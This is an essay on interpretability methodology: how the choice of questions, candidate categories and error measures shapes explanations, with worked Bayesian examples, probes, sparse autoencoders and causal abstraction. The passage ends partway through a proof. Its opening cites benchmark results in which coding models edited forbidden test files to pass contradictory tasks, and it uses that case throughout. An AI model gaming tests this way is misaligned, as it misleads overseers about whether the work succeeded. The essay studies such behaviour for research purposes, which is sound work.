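# Fitted or validated: how the choice of categories shapes explanations of AI models

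## The difference between fitting an explanation and validating it

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain why an artificial neural network produces the outputs it does. The developers of a large language model can read every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labeled. To give a useful explanation, researchers therefore bring in categories from outside, such as a concept the network may represent, an algorithm it may carry out, a motive, or a persona. These categories are latent, meaning that researchers can't observe them directly and instead infer them from what the network computes or does. Several categories often account for the same observation, and an explanation can look principled only because its author had a lot of freedom in choosing among them.

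*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave language models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass. In one variant, the test file required two different results from the same input. The instructions prohibited changes to the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 still used shortcuts to pass 54% of the contradictory tasks derived from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. More than 79% of the shortcuts taken by Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder were edits to the test file.

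Suppose three researchers study the same transcript, in which a model rewrites a failing test. The first trains a small classifier on the network's internal numbers and finds that it can tell contradictory tests from consistent ones. She explains the edit by a concept, saying that the model recognised a faulty test and corrected it. The second traces which components of the network contribute to the edit and explains it by an algorithm, saying that the network finds the file named in the error message and changes it. The third reads the model's written reasoning and explains the edit by a motive, saying that the model wanted a passing result.

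Fit is how well an explanation reproduces the data its author used to choose or tune it. All three explanations fit well, but that cannot distinguish between them, because each researcher saw the edit before picking a category. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating incidents of this kind, states the general problem as "behavior underdetermines motivation".

Validating an explanation means testing it against stated rivals, in a way it could fail, on data or interventions that nobody used to choose it. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson describe how to do this in practice, by finding a change to the prompt or the environment for which the competing hypotheses predict different behaviour. In the test-editing case, if the model is correcting faulty tests, it should leave a difficult but correct test alone. If it edits whatever file the error message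 names, it should edit a different file when the message names one. If it is trying to get a pass, it should look for another way to get one when the test file is read-only.

Some results from Zhong and colleagues bear on these predictions, although the team designed the experiments to reduce cheating, not to distinguish between explanations. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. That counts somewhat against a strong version of the motive explanation, although a model with that motive might also cheat less if it lacked the skill to get a pass another way. The team also gave models a phrase to submit if they found an error in the task. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI's o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. "It wants to pass no matter what" therefore describes GPT-5 and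 o3 poorly, since they cheated much less when they could hand the task back. But the new instruction changed more than one thing, and the difference between models suggests that one explanation may not cover them all.

Prompt wording also affects how often models take shortcuts. On simpler single-file tasks, where the models had no tools, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, counting every kind of shortcut. An explanation that a researcher chose from runs under one prompt may describe little of a model's behavior under other prompts.

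Fitting an explanation can be hard to distinguish from validating it, even in careful work. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied a coding error in Google's Gemma-3-27B. The model was explaining a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min, and it misstated the range of values the function returns in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the parameters a and b reduced the error to 1 of 30. The explanation that the names misled the model predicts this drop, but the renaming tests that explanation only if the explanation came first. In this method, an automated investigator runs 5 to 15 such experiments and then writes an explanation that sums them up, so the renaming is part of the evidence the explanation was fitted to. Trying another pair of names would be a new test. Karvonen and colleagues are cautious about the written explanations. They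 find them often compelling but expect many to be partly wrong, and they score their evaluations only on the measured outcomes of the experiments.

Fitting is still useful for generating hypotheses. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on establishing why models take concerning actions, proposes generating hypotheses by reading a model's reasoning, then testing them by changing its environment. In the literature, "validation" often has a weaker meaning than it does here. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited 10 interpretability papers and found a recurring pattern of reporting a score, such as how well a simplified network reproduces the original's outputs, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions under which the score would support it. Much of what those papers call validation is what this section calls fit.

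### What researchers measure and change inside a network

A network computes in layers, and for each input, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and has activations for each token at each layer, so one long transcript yields many millions of numbers.

A feature is a single unit, or a direction in activation space, that researchers take to stand for one category, such as "this code contains an error". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles because both are unseen entities that researchers have to posit and discover.

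Two common tools for finding features are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect one chosen category from the activations. Training it takes labelled examples, which here are transcripts with contradictory tests and transcripts with consistent ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary it builds during training. These features come without names, so a person or, more often today, another language model has to describe each one afterwards.

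A circuit is a subset of the network's components that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. Evidence for a circuit comes from interventions, in which the researcher changes something and records the effect. Researchers can change the input by rewriting the prompt, or change the activations directly, for instance by ablating a component (overwriting its activation with zero or another uninformative value).

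Steering adds a feature's direction to a model's activations while the model runs, to change its output in a chosen way. Successful steering shows that the direction has an effect, but it does not establish what the direction represents because, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out, for many proposed features, intervening on one alters several behaviours at once.

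### The questions, the candidates and the measure of error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and, using a standard analysis of the time, found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used in place of the network to answer certain questions about it. This gives probes and circuits a common form, although they look like very different kinds of explanation. Anyone who builds a surrogate makes three choices, knowingly or not.

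- μ is the set of questions that the explanation must answer, with a weight on each (formally, a probability distribution over questions). A question may concern what the network does when left alone, or what it would do under an intervention.
- E is the candidate set, the class of explanations that the analysis is able to return. It may contain all linear classifiers, all subsets of components, or a list of six motives.
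- D is the measure of error, a rule for how far an explanation's answer lies from the true one.

Together they give each candidate explanation e a score, which the paper calls its risk:

L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(true answer to q, answer to q given by e)

To estimate the risk of an explanation e, a researcher draws a question, gets the true answer from the network and the answer that follows from e, measures the gap between them with D, and averages over many draws. The best explanation is the member of E with the lowest risk. If D is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, a probe that labels 90 of 100 transcripts correctly has an estimated risk of 0.10.

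The table fills in the choices for two of the explanations of the test edit.

| Choice | Probe for contradictory tests | Circuit for editing the test file |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (μ) | Which label goes with these activations? | What does the network output on these inputs? The circuit's answer is the output that remains after the researcher ablates everything outside it. |
| Candidate set (E) | Linear classifiers on the activations of a layer | Subsets of the network's components |
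| Error (D) | Classification loss, such as the share of wrong labels | Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions, which is zero when they are identical |

The probe's μ contains no questions about what the network would do if its activations were different, so the probe can reach high accuracy on a category that plays no part in the edit. The circuit analysis does intervene, but it compares only final outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement between final outputs behavioural faithfulness. They reserve the term explanatory faithfulness for explanations whose intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. A circuit can be behaviourally faithful without meeting this second standard.

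Nobody can ask every question in μ, so a researcher samples some, computes each candidate explanation's average error on the sample, and keeps the candidate with the lowest. That average measures fit. Fresh questions from the same μ give a fairer estimate of the risk and help reveal whether a candidate did well by luck, but they don't test the choice of μ. If a probe succeeds on new transcripts, the category is readable in those transcripts too, but this doesn't show whether the model used the category when it edited the file. Testing that claim requires interventions.

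### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the field's documented problems into four failures.

Estimation error means that the result depends on accidents of the sample, the random seed or the analysis settings, or on a failure to correct for the number of tests. In the standard example, the salmon scan, the analysis tested a great many small volumes separately, and some passed by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 independent tests for an effect that does not exist produce about 50 apparent findings.

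When the candidate set is misspecified, even the best candidate answers the questions poorly. If a model edited the test because it misread its instructions, and the only candidates are "seeks a high score" and "hides its failures", one of the two will still rank first. The warning sign is a high residual risk, which is the paper's term for the lowest risk that any member of E attains. A researcher who publishes only the ranking of the candidates leaves this figure out.

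Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. For example, if two components of a network each copy the input, and either copy is enough to produce the output, then a circuit containing either component alone reproduces the network's outputs perfectly. The paper calls a task identifiable when exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed in advance to ignore. More data of the same kind cannot break a tie in the risk itself, and the paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations rather than just one.

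The remaining failure is a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what she claims. For example, she may show that a probe can read a concept from a network and then claim that the network computes that concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists causal claims from probing alone among the patterns that reviewers should check for. In that paper's rating exercise, four language models compared claims from interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and each rated between 34.4% and 50.5% of the claims as stronger than the method supports. These figures are rough because agreement among the annotators was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.52 and 0.64 depending on the type of paper, where 1 is perfect agreement.

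The four failures need different remedies. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and comparison with networks that contain no relevant mechanism catches much of the mismatch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four and argues that the most common interpretability tasks suffer from it. Its survey of published failures and small worked example support this claim well but don't measure how widespread the problem is.

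None of this determines which questions, candidates and measure of error a researcher should choose. The paper concedes that no combination is correct independently of the purpose of the research, and that its framework does not stop researchers from choosing one under which a favoured explanation comes out best. The framework requires only that they report their choices, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption rather than a finding. Once the three choices are fixed, it is an objective matter which candidate has the lowest risk. The three researchers with the edited test file could all report their choices, and each could be right about the best explanation within their own candidate set, but they would still disagree about why the model edited the file.

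Dropping awkward questions from μ does not make an explanation unique. When at least one candidate answers every question exactly, dropping questions can add to the candidates tied for best, including a favoured explanation, but cannot remove any. Removing candidates from E can make an explanation unique, because if only one remains, it is always selected, however badly it fits.

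## Choosing the list of candidate categories

An explanation can look well supported only because a better one is missing from the list. Suppose a user tells a coding model to get the tests passing, and the model edits a failing test. An investigator considers only two motives, and estimates that the probability of this edit is 0.02 if the model wants to cheat and 0.01 if it wants to please. These numbers are illustrative.

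Bayes' theorem converts these estimates into a share of support for each candidate. For candidates H₁ to Hₙ and an observed behaviour B:

P(Hᵢ given B) = P(Hᵢ) × P(B given Hᵢ) ÷ [sum over all candidates Hⱼ of P(Hⱼ) × P(B given Hⱼ)]

P(Hᵢ) is the prior, the probability that the investigator assigns to a candidate before she sees the behaviour. Equal priors cancel, so each candidate's share is the probability of the edit under that candidate, divided by the total for the list. The share for "wants to cheat" is 0.02 / 0.03, or 67%. A colleague then suggests that the model read the instruction as permitting the edit, and estimates a 0.20 probability that a model with that reading would edit the test. Adding this candidate raises the total to 0.23.

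| Candidate | Probability it gave the edit | Share on the list of two | Share on the list of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to cheat | 0.02 | 67% | 9% |
| Wants to please | 0.01 | 33% | 4% |
| Read the instruction as permitting it | 0.20 | not listed | 87% |

The model and the edit are the same in both columns. The formula divides by the total for the list, so the shares always add up to 100%, even if every candidate fits badly. The edit was very unlikely under both original motives, but the 67% figure doesn't show this.

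More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. If the model edits the test in five independent runs, the odds favor "wants to cheat" over "wants to please" by 32 (2⁵) to 1, and the probability of "wants to cheat" rises to 97% when those are the only two candidates. Yet under "wants to cheat", the probability of all five edits was only about three in a billion.

The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the list. If she splits "wants to cheat" into "wants a high score" and "wants to avoid work", at 0.02 each, together they get 80% against "wants to please". Equal priors then favor cheating, giving it two thirds of the prior probability instead of half. Ratios between listed candidates are more stable, so they are safer to report than percentages. "Wants to cheat" leads "wants to please" by 2 to 1 in both columns of the table, and adding a candidate doesn't change that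 as long as the old priors keep their proportions.

Any sufficiently detailed description of a behaviour, such as the exact text of an edit, is improbable under every candidate, so a low probability does not by itself show poor fit. For example, a candidate might give an edit to a test a probability of 0.02. If the only options were to edit the test or leave it alone, that candidate gave leaving it alone a probability of 0.98. If there were 50 options, 0.02 is what blind guessing would give. The investigator needs to fix the set of possible behaviours before she can interpret the probability.

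Fixing that set also stops vague categories from winning. Suppose there are ten possible behaviours. "Wants to please" gives each a probability of 0.1, while a more specific rival gives the observed behaviour 0.6. With equal priors, the rival's posterior probability is 0.6 / 0.7, or 86%. Suppose the rival spreads its remaining 0.4 evenly over the other nine behaviours, giving each about 0.04. If the model had done one of those instead, "wants to please" would have won with 69%.

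This penalty on vagueness works only if the investigator writes down the probabilities in advance. If she sees the edit first and decides that it is what an eager-to-please model would do, she may give it 0.6. If she would also have given 0.6 to each of the other nine behaviours after seeing it, her probabilities would add up to 6 instead of 1.

### Why the best available explanation may be false

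Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives a textbook version of the rule, which is to infer that, of a set of candidate explanations, the one that best explains the evidence is true. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the chosen explanation may be "the best of a bad lot".

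The rule compares the candidates only with each other, so van Fraassen argued that it is reliable only if the best candidate on the list usually also beats the explanations nobody thought of. People hardly ever consider every possible explanation, and he found it implausible that they are predisposed to include the right one. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, state the missing premise that none of the explanations we failed to come up with is as good as the best of those we have. They add that the inference would need this premise even if the best of all possible explanations were generally true.

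The discovery of Neptune shows how much one extra candidate can matter. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted it would follow if there were no further planets. On that assumption, the obvious conclusion was that Newton's theory was false. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed an eighth planet, and astronomers found it soon after.

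Peter Lipton defended inference to the best explanation. One of his two replies to van Fraassen was that a researcher can always compare a hypothesis with its negation, and one of the two must be true. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers that a negation usually explains nothing. For example, "The model did not want to cheat" does not explain why the test file changed. Almost any hypothesis that offers some explanation would therefore beat its own negation, whether or not it was true.

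Lipton anticipated this and suggested comparing the negation with a more specific version of the hypothesis. If the specific version ranks higher, the hypothesis must too, because the specific version entails it. But someone still has to score the negation, which, as Dellsén says, was the original difficulty.

Lipton's other reply is that van Fraassen cannot grant that scientists rank theories well and also doubt that the true one tends to be among their candidates. Good ranking relies on background knowledge, and Stathis Psillos similarly argued that this knowledge is close enough to the truth to make scientists' choices well grounded. Dellsén rejects this reply too. The reply seems most plausible in mature fields. A physician choosing among well-studied diseases, for example, has some reason to think that the right one is on her list. Interpretability researchers know much less about what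 language models compute, so the reply gives them little reason to think that their list of motives or features includes the right one.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, instead changes the rule so that a person may infer the best explanation only after forming certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, which typically happens late in an inquiry. A reviewer can apply this standard. "Read the instruction as permitting it" is an easy explanation to think of, so an investigator who never considered it was not entitled to draw a conclusion from the 67%. The standard offers less protection against missing a true explanation that is hard to think of.

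### One image classifier explained with two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of concepts changes an explanation. They explained one ResNet18 network, which classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They took the concepts from two datasets of images with labelled objects and parts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The methods they tested can return only concepts labelled in the dataset, so changing the dataset changes the list of candidate concepts. It also changes the images, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

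Their simplest method predicts the classifier's output from the concepts present in each image, with a penalty that favours short explanations. With ADE20k, the leading concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard (the paper's introduction has "skate-board" instead of scoreboard, probably by mistake). With Pascal, they were plaything and road. "Dog" was an important concept for corn fields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

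The team also applied NetDissect, which labels a neuron with the concept whose image regions best overlap the regions where the neuron is active. Of the 123 neurons that received a label from both datasets, about half received very different ones (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the supplement). For example, NetDissect labeled neuron 239 "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other differences were trivial, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

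One possible explanation is that these neurons respond to several concepts, and the method finds a different one with each dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above the method's threshold for both labels. This does not fully rule out the explanation, because the score also falls when a dataset contains few examples of a concept. A neuron could respond to every pool table in Pascal and still score close to zero for "pool table" there.

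For a third method, TCAV, the team trained a linear probe for each of 32 concepts common to both datasets, separately on each dataset, and used the probe's direction as the concept's vector. They then compared each concept's two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The text gives the average as 0.078, but this appears to be the median. The 32 values listed in the supplement have a median of 0.078 and a mean of 0.087, which matches the mean given in a table.

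Both figures are very low. The layer has 512 units, and 95% of random pairs of directions in a space of that size have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero. The cosines of 18 of the 32 pairs fall within that range. Yet the probes detected their concepts well, with a mean area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Because each vector worked well on the dataset that produced it, the disagreement was visible only by comparison with a second dataset.

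Two vectors with low cosine similarity can still detect the same thing, because classifiers with quite different weights can produce similar outputs when activations are correlated. It would be more direct to test whether the vector from one dataset can sort the images of the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether the network could have used the listed concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room, so the objects should be easier to learn than the room, but they found the reverse. The median concept in Broden, the larger collection that contains both datasets, scored 7.6% on a measure that adjusts for how common each category is, while the median scene class scored 37.5%. The gap was wider for a dataset of bird species, at 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. For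 each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five leading concepts in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene itself, and for "bathroom" all five were.

This comparison favours the scenes, because their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on features learned for another task. The team saw no significant difference when using features from a scene-trained network, which partly eases this concern. It seems reasonable to treat a hard-to-learn concept as a warning sign rather than a refutation.

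### What later work on language models found

Similar experiments on language models have had mixed results. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) extracted function vectors, which summarise a task by adding up the outputs of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens). Vectors for the same concept clustered together across open-ended prompts, even in two languages, but vectors from multiple-choice prompts all clustered together whatever the concept. A researcher who extracted a vector for "antonym" from only one of these formats could easily mistake a property of the format for a property of the concept.

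*From Stories to Features* (2026), by contrast, found evidence of stability. It derived vectors for 1,036 concepts in each of three language models. In Qwen3-8B, the model where it compared extraction formats, the vectors stayed closely aligned across formats. Families of related concepts were also grouped about equally tightly in all three models. The two results need not conflict, since the methods and formats differ, but they mean that nobody should assume stability or instability without testing the method in question.

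The concept may also matter. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained probes for the same visual concept on two categories of data. These probes were generally more similar to each other than to probes for other concepts, but the two probes for an object's orientation had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20.

Stability across formats does not show that the list is good. In *From Stories to Features*, the families combined concepts that the source ontology had placed in different classes, so the list did not fully determine the result. But no family could contain a concept outside the list of 1,036.

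### Whether unsupervised methods avoid the choice

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation always depends on the interpreter's concepts and priors, and on what she wants to do with the explanation. Someone who wants to make a crude intervention may be content with a coarse explanation that would be useless to someone who needs a safety guarantee. They don't consider all explanations equally good, however, because a good one must still match the network's internal steps.

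The opposing view is that researchers can let an algorithm find the categories. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this view in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They distinguish tasks where a concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. When researchers already know the concept, sparse autoencoders have often done worse than simpler tools. In an evaluation they cite, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on an autoencoder's features did not beat classifiers built directly on the model's activations. But a researcher who wants to find out which concepts predict clicks on news headlines doesn't know the answer in advance, and an autoencoder can suggest candidates.

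Some of the features they list support this. One autoencoder trained on speeches in the US Congress has a feature for people named Katie or Kathryn, and one trained on general text has a feature for things that end in "it". Few researchers would have put either on a list of concepts. Finding such features is an advantage over the methods Ramaswamy and colleagues studied, which could return only concepts that someone had labelled.

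The researcher still makes choices that affect which features she gets. She sets the size of the dictionary, which, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, is separate from the unknown number of features in the network. The training objective also restricts what the dictionary can contain. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is. Suppose a network has a feature for dogs and another for poodles, which is active only when the dog feature is. An optimal dictionary can't contain that pair, and may instead contain something like "poodle" and "dog other than a poodle". Dorrell traces several puzzling patterns in autoencoders to the objective, so researchers shouldn't read them as discoveries about the network.

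Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sparse autoencoders as their example of hidden theory. Anyone who trains one brings assumptions to it, which may be sensible. They assume that features are sparse (few are active at once) and correspond to directions in activation space. With some popular designs, they also assume that a weakly active feature is seldom important.

The training data also affects which categories make the list. In Peng and colleagues' examples, an autoencoder trained on headlines has features for Hollywood and cats, while one trained on Congressional speeches has features for the national debt and the Postal Service. This suits a researcher studying those texts, but for someone who wants an inventory of a model's concepts, the training text has already narrowed the list. If two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate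 them without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary hold on the training data but fail more often as new data differs more from it.

Even the random seed affects the list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. They recommend treating the features as a useful decomposition of the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses. More training data makes features more reproducible, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and related measures before its features stabilize.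 Researchers therefore can't infer from a good score that another run would produce the same list.

The language model that names the features works from texts that activate each one, so its vocabulary and those texts limit the possible names. Researchers also use chosen categories to evaluate the discovered features. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) withheld the labels of ADE20k, which Ramaswamy and colleagues also used, and then counted how many of the labelled classes had a matching feature. This is a sensible test of whether the method can recover known concepts, but it would not count a real feature that matched none of the labels.

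Ayonrinde and Jaburi's position holds up better as a general claim, and Peng and colleagues don't really deny it. With an unsupervised method, the researcher doesn't have to name each concept in advance, but she still decides what kind of thing can count as a concept and where to look for it. Such a method is probably most useful for adding candidates she would have missed, which she can then test like any others.

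### Safeguards

Practitioners have few established routines for checking an explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%), while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, but simple safeguards seem most likely to be adopted.

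**A "none of these" option** lets an analysis reject the whole list. It is hard to score because, like the negations Dellsén discusses, it predicts nothing in particular. Suppose the investigator gives "none of these" a prior of 0.1 and splits the rest equally between "wants to cheat" and "wants to please". If she assumes that the edit would have a probability of 0.01 under an unlisted explanation, "none of these" gets a posterior probability of 7%. If she assumes 0.20, it gets 60%. She can't determine from the evidence which number to use.

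A threshold avoids this problem. The investigator sets a minimum standard of fit before looking at the results and reports "none of these" if no candidate meets it. Dellsén mentions such a requirement as one way to repair inference to the best explanation. The threshold is still a judgement, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

A ranking of categories should come with a measure of how well the top category fits on its own. *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a book chapter on examples of this form of reasoning, describes two separate steps, in which a researcher first favours one hypothesis over its rivals and then has to justify accepting it outright. In the test-editing case, this means reporting the 0.02 next to the 67%.

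Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated how much of a model a concept-based explanation could capture when built from a particular dataset. They reset the classifier's final layer and retrained it, separately on Pascal and ADE20k, to reproduce the original network's predictions. Even with all the visual features that feed the final layer, it matched only 63.7% of the predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. They treat these figures as upper bounds for explanations built from each dataset. Even a concept list that reached the Pascal bound would leave more than a third of the predictions unexplained.

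Researchers who propose an explanation have usually spent more time refining it than its rivals, and may include weak rivals without meaning to. People who doubt the explanation have a reason to look for strong ones. It seems best to ask these doubters for rivals before the decisive experiment, and to have them state the probability of each possible result under each rival. They should also get the same opportunity to tune their candidates as the researchers had. This is a practical way to approach Davey's requirement about easily available explanations, although doubters from the same field may share the researchers' blind spots.

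To test whether an explanation depends on the list of candidate categories, a researcher can repeat the analysis with a second list of concepts or motives drawn up by someone else. For a sparse autoencoder, she can change the dictionary size, the training text and the seed. She should decide beforehand which differences count as disagreements, since "plant" and "potted plant" shouldn't but "pool table" and "horse" should. She can also keep the data fixed and add or remove labels, which separates the effect of the labels from that of the images or texts. If the leading explanation changes, she should report it as conditional on the list. If it stays the same, she has evidence that it doesn't depend on those particular lists, though an explanation missing from all of them could still be better.

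Longer lists are harder for readers to use. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, and 56.8% when it used 32. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts. A researcher can stay within that limit by searching a long list and presenting a short explanation, provided she also publishes the long list.

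## Limiting how freely categories may be mapped onto the network

After choosing her categories, a researcher still has to map each one onto the network's activations. If the mapping is flexible enough, she can find almost any category in almost any network. In the test-editing case, she might train a probe to detect contradictory tests. A powerful probe could learn the right labels from incidental details in the activations, such as which project each transcript comes from, and be as accurate as if the network represented the contradiction itself.

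### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They studied probes for grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe can do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the network represents about the sentence.

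To build a control task, the researcher gives each distinct word a random label, then relabels the whole dataset so that the word has that label wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these labels, because she has only just invented them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, one probe labeled parts of speech with about 94% accuracy, but it also reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points lower. The 94% would look much more impressive without that comparison.

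Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural-network probes and were more selective. On a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend on each other, the neural probes were more accurate. Redesigning the neural probes made them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, often didn't make them more selective.

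Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need a baseline but objected that the control task gives each word a single label. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always gets the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels, because activations usually reveal which word the network is reading, and the word determines the label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how briefly one can describe the labels given the activations, which counts the effort a probe needs as well as its errors.

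Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher area under the ROC curve than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent control in the test-editing case would be to shuffle the labels within each project.

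According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. That inference is reasonable if the control covers the relevant shortcuts, but showing that the network uses the property still requires an intervention.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) describes the test in four steps.

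1. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones.
2. She chooses an alignment map, φ, for a layer of the network. This is an invertible function that rewrites the layer's activations as an equally long list of new numbers. She assigns some of these numbers to a variable in the algorithm.
3. She runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. In the rewritten list for the base, she replaces the numbers for the chosen variable with those from the source. She then converts the list back into activations with the inverse of φ, and lets the network finish.
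4. She makes the same replacement in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which they do agree.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two-digit addition. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the result is more than 9, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. The base input is 27 + 64 and the source input is 18 + 11.

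| Step | Base: 27 + 64 | Source: 18 + 11 | Base with the source's carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ones digits | 7 + 4 = 11 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ones digit of the answer | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 |
| Output | 91 | 29 | 81 |

The swap counts as a success if the network also outputs 81. This test is more demanding than probing, because 81 is the wrong sum and a competent network would not normally give it.

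Researchers usually don't know in advance which map to use, so they train one. In distributed alignment search, the standard method, they make many swaps and adjust the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's, keeping the network's weights fixed. The search optimises for the same agreement that IIA measures, so a high score may partly reflect what the map has learned.

### With an unrestricted map, every algorithm fits

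Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that IIA is uninformative if the researcher may use any alignment map at all. Given any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it, there is a map under which every swap succeeds. The swaps in question use only values that arise from real inputs, as they do in practice. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
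- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. The team proves that the second holds almost surely for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. The third can fail for a model with a very large vocabulary, but earlier work suggests that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice.

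In the proof, the map first converts each activation pattern that an actual input produces into a list of numbers, each of which is enough to identify the entire input. Such a code exists because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, so there are always enough different numbers. The number assigned to the carry therefore identifies "27 + 64", which determines the carry and any other variable.

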